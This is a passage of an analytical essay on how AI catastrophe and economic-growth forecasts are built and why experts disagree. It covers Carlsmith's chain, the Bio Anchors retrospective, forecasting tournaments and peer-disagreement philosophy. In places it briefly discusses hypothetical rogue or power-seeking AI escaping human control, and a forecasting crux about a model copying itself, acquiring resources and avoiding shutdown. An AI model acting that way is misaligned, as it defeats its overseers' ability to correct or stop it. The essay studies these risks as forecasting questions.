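In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates, a health economist by background, concluded from a difference of this kind that most people who worry about AI overestimate the danger. Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk for their probabilities on a modified version of Carlsmith's chain. The survey assumed that AGI would be invented, set no deadline and left out cases where someone deliberately gives an AI a catastrophic task. Multiplying the average answers for the steps gave an 18.7% chance of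 catastrophe.

Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a respondent's answer at random for every step and multiplied the answers, so it might combine one person's view of incentives with another's view of whether people could contain a rogue system. About half of the products were below 3%, and around 5% were at 50% or more. Bates summarised them with the geometric mean of the odds, which very high results affect much less than they affect an ordinary average, and got 1.6%.

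The results are low because a high answer in a chain can't cancel out a low one. Four answers of 60% followed by one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%. A further answer of 100% would leave the product at 1.3%, and anything lower would reduce it.

Critics accepted this but objected to the 1.6%. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two urns you draw a ball from, and that 1% of the balls in one urn are red and 49% in the other. Your chance of drawing a red ball is 25%, the ordinary mean. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%, and anyone who relied on that figure would turn down good bets. Similarly, if we don't know whether AI will be easy or hard to control, the probability of catastrophe is the mean over both possibilities. The geometric mean is easier to justify for pooling different people's forecasts. Bates's data partly consist of such forecasts, so the dispute isn't completely one-sided.

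The simulation couldn't have lowered the mean, because when the answers to each step are drawn independently, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, which here is 18.7%. Critics worked with a mean of about 9.7% from the published results, and Bates mentions "perhaps around 15%", so the simulation or the summary must have differed from the survey table. Either way, the fall to 1.6% depends heavily on the choice of average.

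Drawing each answer from a different person also breaks up consistent views. Someone who thinks AI is hard to control may also think, for the same reasons, that a rogue system would be hard to stop. Bates acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle" when the steps are correlated like this.

The spread of the results is still useful because it shows where people disagree. Respondents as a whole gave an average chance of 57% that a rogue AI would go on to disempower humanity, while the 14 who called themselves experts gave an average of 75.9%. This step alone accounts for more than half of the gap between the two groups' overall figures, 18.7% and 29.6%. Specialists in computer security and defence know a lot about containing a capable adversary, so they could probably narrow the disagreement more than another survey of people who read about AI would.

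### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI might kill everyone, thinks long chains of steps mislead people. Someone divides an event into many steps, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies them, and concludes that the event is very unlikely. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

Part of the trouble is that people don't like to give very high probabilities. Suppose ten steps each have a 95% chance of happening, given the earlier ones. The chance that all ten happen is 60%. A cautious forecaster who gives each step 80% will get 11%, although none of the ten estimates looks unreasonable. Dividing the same event into 20 steps would lower the answer further, even though the event would be just as likely to happen.

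People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. The second and third links in the running example have probabilities of 0.28 and 0.37 if it is hard, and 0.02 and 0.03 if it is easy. These average to 0.15 and 0.2, as before. But if people lose control of AI, or someone uses it for mass harm, that is strong evidence that AI was hard to control. The chance that the disaster kills a tenth of humanity then rises from 0.2 to about 0.35, and the overall estimate rises from 2.1% to 3.6%.

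Asking a different specialist about each link makes this mistake more likely. An epidemiologist estimating the death toll may picture the AI systems she uses at work, when she should picture systems that have already defeated their developers, the security services and everyone else who tried to stop them. Whoever collects the estimates should describe that situation to her before asking for a number.

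A chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith accepts that his estimate is a minimum even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, since one could happen without all six steps. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive to do so. If a forecaster's three links covered only loss of control, and deliberate misuse added an independent 1% risk, the total would be 3.1%.

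Yudkowsky's examples included a post by Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier obstacles not having occurred, as Yudkowsky says people should. He agreed that misusing the method can make things look much less likely than they are, but thought it was probably good in general.

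Kaufman is right about the mathematics. The chance that several things all happen always equals the product of their conditional probabilities, so any mistake must be in the numbers or the choice of steps. Carlsmith adds that some outcomes do require many things to go wrong, and that a direct guess can hide how many. For example, a forecaster who says "10%" without naming any steps may have overlooked one.

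Listing alternative routes to an outcome can cause an equally large error in the opposite direction. If a forecaster names ten independent ways that AI could cause a catastrophe and gives each 5%, the chance of at least one is 40%. If the right figure for each were 1%, the total would be under 10%. People who dislike giving very high probabilities may be just as reluctant to give very low ones, which would lead them to underestimate risks that require a long chain of steps and overestimate the total risk from a long list of dangers.

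Forecasters can check an estimate by dividing the same event into different sets of steps. Carlsmith tried three steps instead of six, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also rewrote the steps as ways for things to go well. He admits that the agreement isn't strong evidence, because he already had the six-step version in mind and was trying to be consistent.

Bates's survey allows a slightly better check, because it also asked for the overall risk directly. The average answer was 23.2%, compared with 18.7% from the chain. For the self-described experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. The chain gave lower estimates, as Yudkowsky would expect, but only by about a fifth to a quarter. Some of that difference may come from multiplying average answers, which ignores any tendency of the same people to be worried about every step. But respondents gave both answers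 in one sitting and may have adjusted them to match.

A bias that lowers estimates by a quarter is too small to explain why some people say 2% and others 25%. But Carlsmith's chain has only six steps, and the bias should be worse in longer chains.

### What happened to biological anchors

Bio Anchors, the 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra that Karnofsky relied on, combined fields differently. Enough time has passed to check several of its inputs separately.

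*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective by Scott Alexander, explains Cotra's method. Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI of the time, had taken about 10²³ arithmetic operations. Cotra estimated how many more a transformative system would need by taking a weighted average of several comparisons with biology, one of them with the computing capacity of the human brain. She then projected the growth of "effective compute", the amount of computation available multiplied by how efficiently AI developers can use it. The forecast date is when effective compute reaches the required amount.

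Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, now has data for 2020 to 2025 that Cotra couldn't have had. In a 2025 report card, John Crox used this data to check her inputs and those of a later model.

| Input | Main field | How it held up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computation needed for transformative AI | Neuroscience, machine learning | Still untested |
| Money that companies would spend on it | Economics | Close |
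| Price of computation | Computer engineering, economics | Close |
| Length of training runs | Machine learning | Left out, though longer runs have added to growth |
| Improvement in algorithms | Machine learning | Expected about 30% a year, was about 200% |

The forecast of spending is impressive because few people in 2020 expected companies to build data centres on today's scale. Alexander also credits Cotra with seeing that more computation would produce much better AI, which many of her critics doubted. But her central date, in the early 2050s, no longer seems plausible to him. Most current estimates that he takes seriously fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

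The least accurate input came from machine learning, the field closest to the question. Cotra relied mainly on an image recognition study, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of roughly 70% a year. She thought progress towards transformative AI would be slower, at about 30% a year, because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that no system can yet do. This adjustment was reasonable, but it made her estimate less accurate.

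Later research suggests why the study misled her. Algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the improvements. Matching a 2012 image recogniser was an easy task by 2019.

The error compounds, so after five years at Cotra's rate of 30% a year, algorithms become 3.7 times as efficient, while at the measured rate of 200% they become 243 times as efficient, a difference of about 65-fold. Suppose transformative AI needs ten billion times the effective compute of GPT-3, and the computation itself grows 3.6-fold a year, as it has recently. Reaching that level would take about 15 years with Cotra's rate for algorithms and just under ten with the measured rate. The example shows how much one input can change a forecast date, although growth can't continue at that pace indefinitely because companies will run short of money or electricity.

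Cotra warned readers that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of her model. Specialists reviewed the report, but a reviewer who checks whether each input is reasonable may not ask which one would change the answer most if it were wrong. Someone could have found that out in 2020 by changing each input in turn and seeing how much the forecast date moved.

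In 2023 Tom Davidson published a model that extended Cotra's to include AI systems helping to develop better ones. According to Alexander, this moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. He argues that this feedback can't explain why events have outpaced Cotra's forecast, because it had barely begun to have an effect. Davidson's model also underestimated algorithmic progress. Cotra had moved her own forecast to about 2040 by 2022.

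When a 2025 update put Epoch's growth rates into Davidson's model, the projected date for full automation of the economy moved from about 2040 to 2034. It moved to around 2030 when the update also assumed that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Nobody had measured that 2.5%, so the change to 2034 has much better support than the further change to 2030.

Critics who side with Yudkowsky judge Cotra more harshly than Alexander does. They think the amount of computation needed is the hard part of the problem and that she got it badly wrong. Alexander thinks her biological comparisons fit both the progress so far and how far AI still seems to have to go, but he admits that the second judgement is subjective. Nobody can say how much computation a transformative system needs until someone builds one. The critics also suspect that people adjust the inputs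 until they get a date they already believed. One early reader who changed the inputs to suit his own views got a median of about 2030, though he said that working through the model had changed his mind.

A model that can give 2030 or 2053 doesn't settle when transformative AI will arrive, but two people with different dates can use it to find which input they disagree about. Cotra's critics in 2020 could have named algorithmic progress as that input and bet on it, and the bet would have been settled within five years.

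### Allowing for a mistaken argument

A chain can also fail in a way that none of its ranges cover, because the whole argument might be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem, known as model error, when some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. A report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the risk if its argument is sound. The full probability is

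P = P(sound) × p + P(unsound) × q,

where p is the report's answer and q is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is unsound.

Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a serious mistake, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The risk is then just over one in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility of a mistake. That is about a thousand times the report's estimate of one in a billion.

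The chance that a paper's argument is flawed is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all journals were scrutinised as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Even simple arithmetic goes wrong surprisingly often. Hospital staff make dosing errors in about 1–2% of cases, though lives depend on the dose, and a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found mistakes in about 11% of the statistical results.

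For AI forecasts, the chance of a mistaken argument must be much higher. Ord and colleagues suggest estimating it by considering separately whether the background theory, the model and the calculations are right. Someone might be 90% sure that the general picture of AI behind the three-link chain is right, 80% sure that the links capture the main ways a catastrophe could happen, and 97% sure of the arithmetic. Multiplying these gives about a 70% chance that the argument is sound. Bio Anchors failed because its model used the wrong rate of algorithmic progress. Its theory that more computation would produce better AI has held up so far, and nobody has blamed its arithmetic.

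With 70% trust in the chain, the result depends on the fallback, q.

| Chain's answer | Fallback | Result at 70% trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.1% | 1% | 1.8% |
| 2.1% | 10% | 4.5% |
| 2.1% | 50% | 16.5% |
| 95% | 10% | 69.5% |

Allowing for error moves an estimate towards the fallback. With a fallback of 10%, someone who began at 2.1% should more than double their estimate, and someone who was 95% sure of doom should lower theirs to 69.5%. People on either side who appeal to humility can't know whether it supports them until they have chosen a fallback, though they often assume that it does.

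The choice of fallback can affect the estimate more than the chain does. In the 4.5% estimate, the chain contributes 1.5 percentage points and the fallback contributes three, so a forecaster who studies the three links carefully but barely considers the 10% has neglected the larger contribution.

The fallback is what the forecaster would believe after learning only that the chain was wrong. It could come from other people's forecasts. Using AIRO's 6% would give an estimate of 3.3%, and using LEAP's 2% would leave the estimate at 2.1%. But anyone who based a forecast on a similar chain may have made the same mistake, so it's worth finding out how they reached their numbers. The AI researchers' median of 10% is a poor fallback because they were asked a different question.

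A forecaster can also draw the fallback from history, using a reference class, which is a set of past cases that supplies a base rate. No technology since the industrial revolution has killed a tenth of humanity within five years, which suggests a low number. But chimpanzees have not done well since humans, a more intelligent species, appeared, which suggests a higher one. Carlsmith calls that comparison suggestive but far from conclusive, partly because chimpanzees had no say in how humans developed. A forecaster can get almost any fallback by choosing the right class, so the choice needs defending as much as the links do.

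A forecast that relies on one argument also needs an estimate to fall back on if that argument is wrong. The best source for this estimate is a second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions. If each argument has a 70% chance of being sound, and their flaws are independent, there is only a 9% chance that both are wrong. The estimate used when both fail then has much less effect on the forecast.

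Falling back on a second estimate in case a model is wrong can make a forecast worse. Open Philanthropy had several models of AI timing, and a commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* recalls that Bio Anchors was the only one with a median about 30 years away. Someone who gave 70% weight to its 80% chance of transformative AI by 2100, and 30% weight to the bare-probability report's 20% chance, would have estimated 62%, close to Karnofsky's two-thirds. Progress since 2020 suggests that even the Bio Anchors forecast was too late. If so, the fallback moved the estimate in the wrong direction, but it was still a reasonable precaution because nobody could have known in 2020 which way the model would err.

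Forecasters also have to avoid counting the same doubt twice. Carlsmith suspected that detailed pictures of the future are usually wrong, and he knew that most people he discussed AI with were already worried about it. He tried to allow for both when choosing his six probabilities. Anyone who applies the formula should therefore trust his 5% more than an estimate that made no such allowance.

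## What happened when the disciplines argued it out

In 2022 the XPT paid superforecasters and experts to explain their forecasts to one another over several months and see who changed their mind. By the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

Participants also forecast whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100, a rate that would double it in five years. According to Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), the median superforecaster put the probability at 5% before the debates and 2.5% afterward. The median AI expert stayed at 25%, so the gap between the groups grew from fivefold to tenfold.

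The tournament covered dozens of questions, so perhaps nobody had spent long enough on the arguments about AI.

### Two months on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute tested that explanation in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 participants, whom the organisers picked because they disagreed. The 11 worried participants were all domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and people in effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk seriously, recommended them. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts.

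Each participant spent between 20 and 80 hours on the project and had to summarise the other side's main arguments to that side's satisfaction. Neither group changed its forecasts much. At the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The gap is far wider than the XPT's, but the organisers had chosen people for their disagreement, so its size is weak evidence of how far the disciplines differ. The lack of change is more informative, because simple misunderstanding can't explain much of it if the summaries satisfied the other side.

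The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by about 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the strongest was whether an organisation that tests AI models would conclude that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A question can sound important without being a crux. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of Eve, who puts the risk of AI doom at 3% and sees a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least 100 people before 2030. She would still put the risk of doom at 3% after such an attack, so the question has no value for her.

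By the participants' own forecasts, settling one of the best questions would close only about 5% of the gap on average, or one percentage point out of 20. Probability theory helps explain why. A person's current estimate should equal the average of what they would believe after a yes and after a no, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. If both sides give a yes the same probability, they should therefore expect the gap between them to stay the same on average. Settling a question can be expected to bring them closer only if they disagree about how likely a yes is.

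Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worried forecaster is at 20% and would move to 32% if the answer to some question were yes, or 12% if it were no. A sceptic is at 1% and would move to 5.5% or 0.5%. These numbers are consistent only if the worried forecaster gives a yes a 40% chance and the sceptic gives it 10%. A yes would widen the gap between them from 19 percentage points to 26.5, and a no would narrow it to 11.5. If the right chance of a yes is 25%, halfway between theirs, the gap will average about 15 points, a fifth less than before.

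The real participants could expect much less than that. Either they predicted similar things for the years up to 2030, or they would have revised their estimates very little whatever happened. In both cases, most of their disagreement was about what would happen after 2030.

The two groups agreed much more about the next thousand years. When the institute asked about a broader set of harms from AI, including a major fall in population, very low well-being and extinction, the sceptics' median forecast was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. 80,000 Hours called this one of the project's most thought-provoking conclusions in *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024).

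The longer deadline doesn't fully explain the rise from 0.12% to 30%, because the event changed as well. If the 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100, which is still about 19 times 0.12%. So the sceptics must have expected the danger to come mostly later, or most of the harm to fall short of an existential catastrophe. The running example has a deadline of 2050, so it falls in the period where the two sides disagree most.

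### Economists and technologists

The disciplines disagree most clearly about economic growth. This disagreement matters to the running example because an economy that AI is transforming would probably depend on it sooner and leave governments less time to react. The disagreement about growth is also easier to study than the one about extinction, because both sides have published their methods.

Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, collected 14 forecasts, seven of which are shown here.

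| Forecast | Effect on yearly growth | Main assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daron Acemoglu, 2024 | Adds 0.07 percentage points | AI affects 4.6% of tasks within ten years |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025 | Adds 0.15 points | AI affects 10–15% of GDP within two decades and creates no new products |
| International Monetary Fund, 2025 | Adds 0.2 points in Europe | Acemoglu's method, adapted to Europe |
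| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | Adds 1.5 points | AI could do up to a quarter of current work |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2023 | Adds 2.8 points | Mental work becomes 30% more productive, and innovation speeds up |
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | Raises growth to 18% | Machines can do all work within 20 years |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Raises growth to 30% | Investment in computing rises about 50-fold |

Asterisk's essay divides forecasters into economists, who nearly all expect AI to add less than three percentage points to growth, and technologists, who expect much more. People at AI companies have made similarly bold claims. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* quotes Dario Amodei on growth of 10–15% a year, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner on 30% a year "and beyond".

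The forecasters don't divide neatly into two camps. Anton Korinek, an economist, helped write both the forecast of 2.8 extra points and the one of 18% growth. The forecasts differ because the later paper assumed machines would take over all work, whereas the earlier one assumed they would mostly help people do it. Ege Erdil, lead author on Epoch AI's model, says he does not personally expect growth in the United States to average 30% over the next ten years. Wachter and Wachter, a finance professor and her co-author at an investment firm, put expected long-run growth at about 7%, which fits neither camp.

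The low forecasts also support one another less than they would if they were independent. The International Monetary Fund and the European Central Bank both used Acemoglu's method, and Penn Wharton used the same estimate as he did, that companies would find it profitable to automate 23% of exposed tasks. If that estimate is too low, all of these forecasts are too low. Some of the higher forecasts share inputs too. The Bank for International Settlements took its assumption about productivity from Goldman Sachs and from Baily and his colleagues.

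Acemoglu assumed that AI could help with 20% of tasks in the American economy and that companies would profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He estimated that automation would save 27% of the labour cost of each automated task. Labour is a little over half of the total cost, so the saving is about 15% of each task's total cost. Multiplying 15% by 4.6% gives a saving of roughly 0.7% across all tasks over the decade.

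Technologists usually object that 4.6% is far too few tasks, but the same calculation with 30% of tasks automated would give only 4.5% over ten years, or less than half a percentage point a year. Epoch AI's model can produce growth of more than 20% a year once AI has automated that share, so the two methods differ about fortyfold even when they agree on how much work AI can do. Acemoglu counts savings on work that people already do. In Epoch AI's model, investors also put enormous sums into computing, which pays for more AI labour and better AI. Testing a language model would not settle which approach to use.

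### Is the dispute about AI or the economy?

Few people build a model and publish it, so published forecasts can't show how many people share each view. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) instead asked four groups the same questions between October 2025 and February 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the groups consisted of 69 prominent economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 forecasters with strong records, and 401 members of the public.

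The median forecast in every group was growth of about 2.5% a year, close to US growth in 2025. Economists, AI experts and superforecasters all expected AI to be significantly more capable by 2030. *AI's phony war?*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, concludes that the divide mostly disappears once both sides have to forecast, "except where it matters most".

That conclusion needs some care, because a median doesn't show how likely people think an extreme outcome is. An AI expert could give a 25% chance to a year of 15% growth before 2100, as the median expert in the XPT did, and still name 2.5% as the most reasonable single forecast. Forecasts also differed widely within groups. Peter McCluskey, the superforecaster who had been more worried about AI than most in the XPT, reports in Bayesian Investor's *FRI’s Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026) forecasting growth of 32% a year when his group's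 median was 2.5%.

Karger and colleagues examined how much of the experts' disagreement came from beliefs about how fast AI would progress and how much came from beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Beliefs about the economy accounted for most of the disagreement.

A rough calculation shows how this can happen. The economists gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 14% chance. For growth without rapid progress, we can use the 2025 American rate of 2.4%, though Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) gives 2% as the usual rate. For growth with rapid progress, Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a forecast of 3.5% by 2050. Someone who accepts these figures should expect growth of 0.14 × 3.5% + 0.86 × 2.4%, or about 2.6%. Doubling the chance of rapid progress would raise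 this only to 2.7%. Someone who kept the 14% but thought rapid progress would bring growth of 15% would expect 4.2%.

Economists often defend their low forecasts by pointing to weak links, the parts of a job that slow down the rest. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) says he thinks this idea explains much of the gap between economists and AI optimists. He discusses a paper by the growth economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in which AI raises output by about 4% by 2040 and an explosion in growth might become detectable after 2100.

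Most of the gain in output from automating a job comes from automating the last few tasks. Suppose making something takes ten hours of work, and AI becomes able to do three hours' worth instantly at no cost. People still have to do the other seven, so the same workforce can make at most 10/7, or about 1.43, times as much. If the change takes ten years, output grows by about 3.6% a year. If AI becomes able to do nine of the ten hours' work, output rises tenfold, or about 26% a year over the same period. If it can do all ten, labour no longer limits output.

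The example also makes the finding about the economy a little harder to interpret. The scenarios in the survey described AI in 2030, but some of the growth forecasts were for 2050. Two people could agree about AI in 2030 but disagree about whether robots will be able to do the remaining work by 2045, and so give very different growth forecasts. The analysis would count this as a disagreement about the economy, though it is partly about what AI will be able to do. Faster progress on benchmarks before 2030 wouldn't settle that disagreement.

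### Why so few people changed their minds

Asterisk's essay, which appears to be by the economist Matt Clancy, argues that people disagree because they start with different beliefs about how quickly the world can change, and the arguments about AI are too weak to overcome them. Its author has tried for years to persuade people that AI won't cause explosive growth. Clancy took the sceptical side against Tamay Besiroglu in *The Great Inflection?* in 2023, and the essay reports that people are still having the same debate with the same arguments.

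He cites Jones and Tonetti's work as an example of a weak argument. Their model produces explosive growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, so it can't persuade anyone who doesn't already know which assumptions are right.

Weak arguments can leave a gap between forecasts even when everyone responds to them rationally. An argument's strength, like that of an expert's opinion, is a ratio by which readers should multiply their odds. If a new argument favours explosive growth by 1.5 to one, someone at 5% should move to about 7%, and someone at 25% should move to 33%, which leaves them further apart in percentage points. Only overwhelming evidence would bring the two close together near the top of the scale. A ratio of about 170 would take the first person to 90% and the second to 98%.

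This explains why the XPT's experts stayed at 25%, but not why the superforecasters fell from 5% to 2.5%. Their fall implies they found the case against explosive growth about twice as strong as the case for it. Experts who agreed would have dropped from 25% to about 14%. The two groups evidently judged the arguments differently, unless the change in the superforecasters' median was partly noise. The superforecasters had also debated among themselves first, which may have reinforced their doubts.

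The essay acknowledges that its explanation may be circular, because if an argument's strength is its power to persuade, an argument that changes nobody's mind is weak by definition. A fairer test would show the arguments to people who have no position yet. If their views shifted a lot, the arguments would be strong and the original debaters stubborn. Field's experiment with short texts was a small step toward such a test, but most of his readers were AI researchers who already had opinions.

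Different starting beliefs may come from different base rates. Conversable Economist quotes Jones as observing that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Anyone who had foreseen this might have predicted an unrecognisable economy, yet American growth stayed at about 2%. An economist who remembers that will want unusually good evidence before forecasting 20%. Technologists can also use history. The growth projection Karnofsky cited drew on a much longer record, in which growth had sped up.

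If base rates explain the disagreement, people should differ more about the distant future than about the next few years, and they should differ about radical change in general as well as about AI. The evidence on timing fits, since the XPT's most worried participants gave extreme forecasts only for the distant future, and the adversarial collaboration found few questions before 2030 that would bring the two sides together. A better test would be whether the same people also disagree about other radical changes, such as life extension or fusion power, because beliefs about AI models could hardly explain that disagreement.

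Poor incentives could also keep people from agreeing. The XPT rewarded participants for predicting the other group's forecasts, which gave them a reason to understand its arguments but not to accept them. Lack of effort was probably not the main problem, since participants in the adversarial collaboration worked much harder on a single subject and still did not converge. But neither project could pay people for accuracy about the distant future, so it is unclear whether they would have been more willing to change their minds with something to lose.

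Careers also create incentives. Hindustan Times' *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists* reports that most academic economists seem uninterested in studying AI, and quotes a prominent one who is shocked by how few of his colleagues have tried to talk to Anthropic or OpenAI. On the other side, Besiroglu is now chief executive of Mechanize, according to Alma Mater's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*. He was already arguing for explosive growth in 2023, so he can't have come to that view because of his current job. More probably, people who expect AI to transform the economy go to work on it.

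That would be a selection effect, and it would make the disciplines look far apart when their most prominent members are compared and much closer when they are surveyed more widely. This is roughly what happened. Public forecasts range from 0.07 extra points of growth to 30% growth, while the medians in the survey by Karger and colleagues were nearly identical. The Hindustan Times article also reports that the study of AI's economic effects is moving out of universities. If the economists who expect the most from AI leave for AI companies, those who remain will look more sceptical as a group even if nobody changes their mind.

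Selection can't explain why individuals who already disagree keep their views after weeks of discussion. Different starting beliefs and weak evidence explain that better, though they don't explain why the superforecasters moved away from the experts. Poor incentives have the least direct support, mainly because nobody has found a way to test their effect on questions about 2100.

Evidence about growth should become stronger well before then. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) traces the dispute to three assumptions and argues that they can already be tested. Total growth may be a poor test for the next few years, because Goldman Sachs expects a productivity boom only after about half of businesses have adopted a technology, which has historically taken around 20 years. Total growth will be a much better test by 2035. In Epoch AI's model, the world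 economy is growing by 30% a year by then, so growth of 3% would be strong evidence against the model. Sustained American growth above about 5% would exceed what nearly all of the economists in Cunningham's collection allowed for.

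## How far disagreement should move an estimate

After two months of discussion, the worried group in the 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk still put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Weak arguments and different starting beliefs may explain why the groups hardly moved, but they don't show whether the groups should have moved more. Each participant knew that about ten thoughtful people had studied the same arguments and reached a very different number, which is a kind of evidence in itself.

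Philosophers usually approach this problem by imagining epistemic peers, people who are about equally likely to be right on the question in dispute. Philosophers disagree about what peers should do.

### Splitting the difference

In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) starts from the premise that people have incomplete evidence and don't always respond to it in the best way. In his best-known example, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. One of them must have made a mistake, and neither has any reason to think it was the other, so both should become much less sure. Christensen argues that disagreement with other competent people often calls for the same response.

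In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) defends the equal weight view, on which people should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as their own. Suppose two equally good judges watch a horse race. One is sure that horse A won, and the other is just as sure that horse B did. If each could reasonably be 70% confident of being right after learning that they disagree, then after 100 such disputes each could conclude, without checking any results, that they had been right in about 70 of them and were the better judge. Elga thinks this is absurd and concludes that each should be only 50% confident.

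His full rule also covers people who aren't peers. Your confidence that you're right should match the chance you would have given yourself, before considering the question, of being right if the two of you disagreed in these circumstances. If you know that your friend can't think straight in hot weather, you might have put that chance at 80% for a hot day, and you should then be 80% confident when you disagree on one. The rule also explains why you can dismiss a friend who says that your share is $450 when the whole bill is less than that.

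In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly objects that on the equal weight view the original evidence stops mattering once people have formed opinions about it. Suppose two peers have the same evidence, which supports a 20% probability. One says 20%, and the other misreads the evidence and says 80%. If they split the difference, as the view requires, both move to 50%, although the first was right. In another of Kelly's cases, the evidence supports 30% but the peers say 70% and 90%. On the equal weight view they are reasonable to settle on 80%, even though they have only confirmed each other's mistake.

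Kelly had gone much further in 2005, when he doubted that another person's opinion should count at all if you already had all of the evidence behind it, since that would mean counting the same evidence twice. He later changed his mind, partly because of cases like that of a mathematician who shows a correct proof to several colleagues, each of whom independently declares it unsound. She should become less certain even though they are wrong, because their verdicts are evidence about whether she has made a mistake. On Kelly's total evidence view, a reasonable person weighs other people's opinions together with the original evidence.

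A forecaster who finds a specific fault in the reasoning behind someone else's AI forecast has a good reason to move less towards it, but one who merely finds the conclusion implausible does not. For example, a critic who had shown in 2020 that Bio Anchors took its rate of algorithmic progress from an unusually easy task could reasonably have kept an earlier date than Cotra's, even if several reviewers had accepted hers.

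Kelly's view gives the two sides no way to tell which of them has read the evidence better, and he accepts that good and bad reasoning can feel the same from the inside. The equal weight view is easier to follow, but Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that not everyone believes it. A philosopher who is 80% sure of the equal weight view and meets a peer who gives it 20% should, by its own standard, drop to 50%.

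The two views often lead to similar results. Kelly agrees that the judges of the horse race should suspend judgement, since each has only what they saw to go on. He also agrees that enough independent opinions can outweigh the original evidence. And he thinks the same evidence can make slightly different probabilities reasonable, in which case neither person has to change their estimate. That might justify two forecasters in keeping estimates of 2% and 3%, but it's much harder to believe that the evidence makes both 0.12% and 20% reasonable.

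### Are the two sides peers?

King (2012), in *Disagreement*, argues that true peers are rare because they must have the same evidence, be equally good at responding to it, and have good reason to think that both of these things are true. He imagines two philosophers who read the same books, attend the same conferences and keep matching logs of the hours they spend thinking about free will. Few real disputes are like that. The adversarial collaboration came closer than most, but its participants had spent their careers learning different things and could not pass on all that experience in two months.

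Some of the evidence is also private, such as what AI company staff know about unreleased models. Elga advises asking what the other person would think if they had your evidence. Suppose an employee puts the risk of catastrophe at 25%, partly because of an alarming internal test, and a superforecaster who doesn't know about the test says 1%. If the superforecaster would say 4% after seeing the results, the employee should take that 4% into account rather than the original 1%. The superforecaster, in turn, might know about dozens of earlier false alarms, and the employee might give a lower estimate after learning about them.

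Forecasters also disagree about many related questions. Elga discusses two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about whether abortion is permissible and about related questions, such as whether people have souls and whether rights are central to ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so even setting aside her own reasoning about abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to be right about it. However intelligent Ann thinks Beth is, she doesn't count her as a peer on that subject, so the equal weight view doesn't require her to move halfway toward Beth's view.

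A safety researcher and an economist might be in the same position as Ann and Beth. They disagree about the risk of catastrophe, but also about whether greater intelligence brings greater power, whether AI can speed up its own development, and how quickly economies can change. Each can say that the other is wrong about nearly every relevant question. One objection is that Ann should treat all these questions as a single disagreement and ask whether Beth is her peer on that. Elga replies that so much of Ann's thinking depends on these questions that setting it all aside would leave her with no definite opinion about Beth's judgement.

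This reply lets people defer mostly to those who already agree with them, which should worry anyone who wants to use it. Elga accepts that it doesn't cover milder disagreements. When two people share most of their outlook and differ on a few questions, they have common ground for judging each other, and the equal weight view then requires them to change their views significantly. But he thinks few disputes about controversial subjects are like this.

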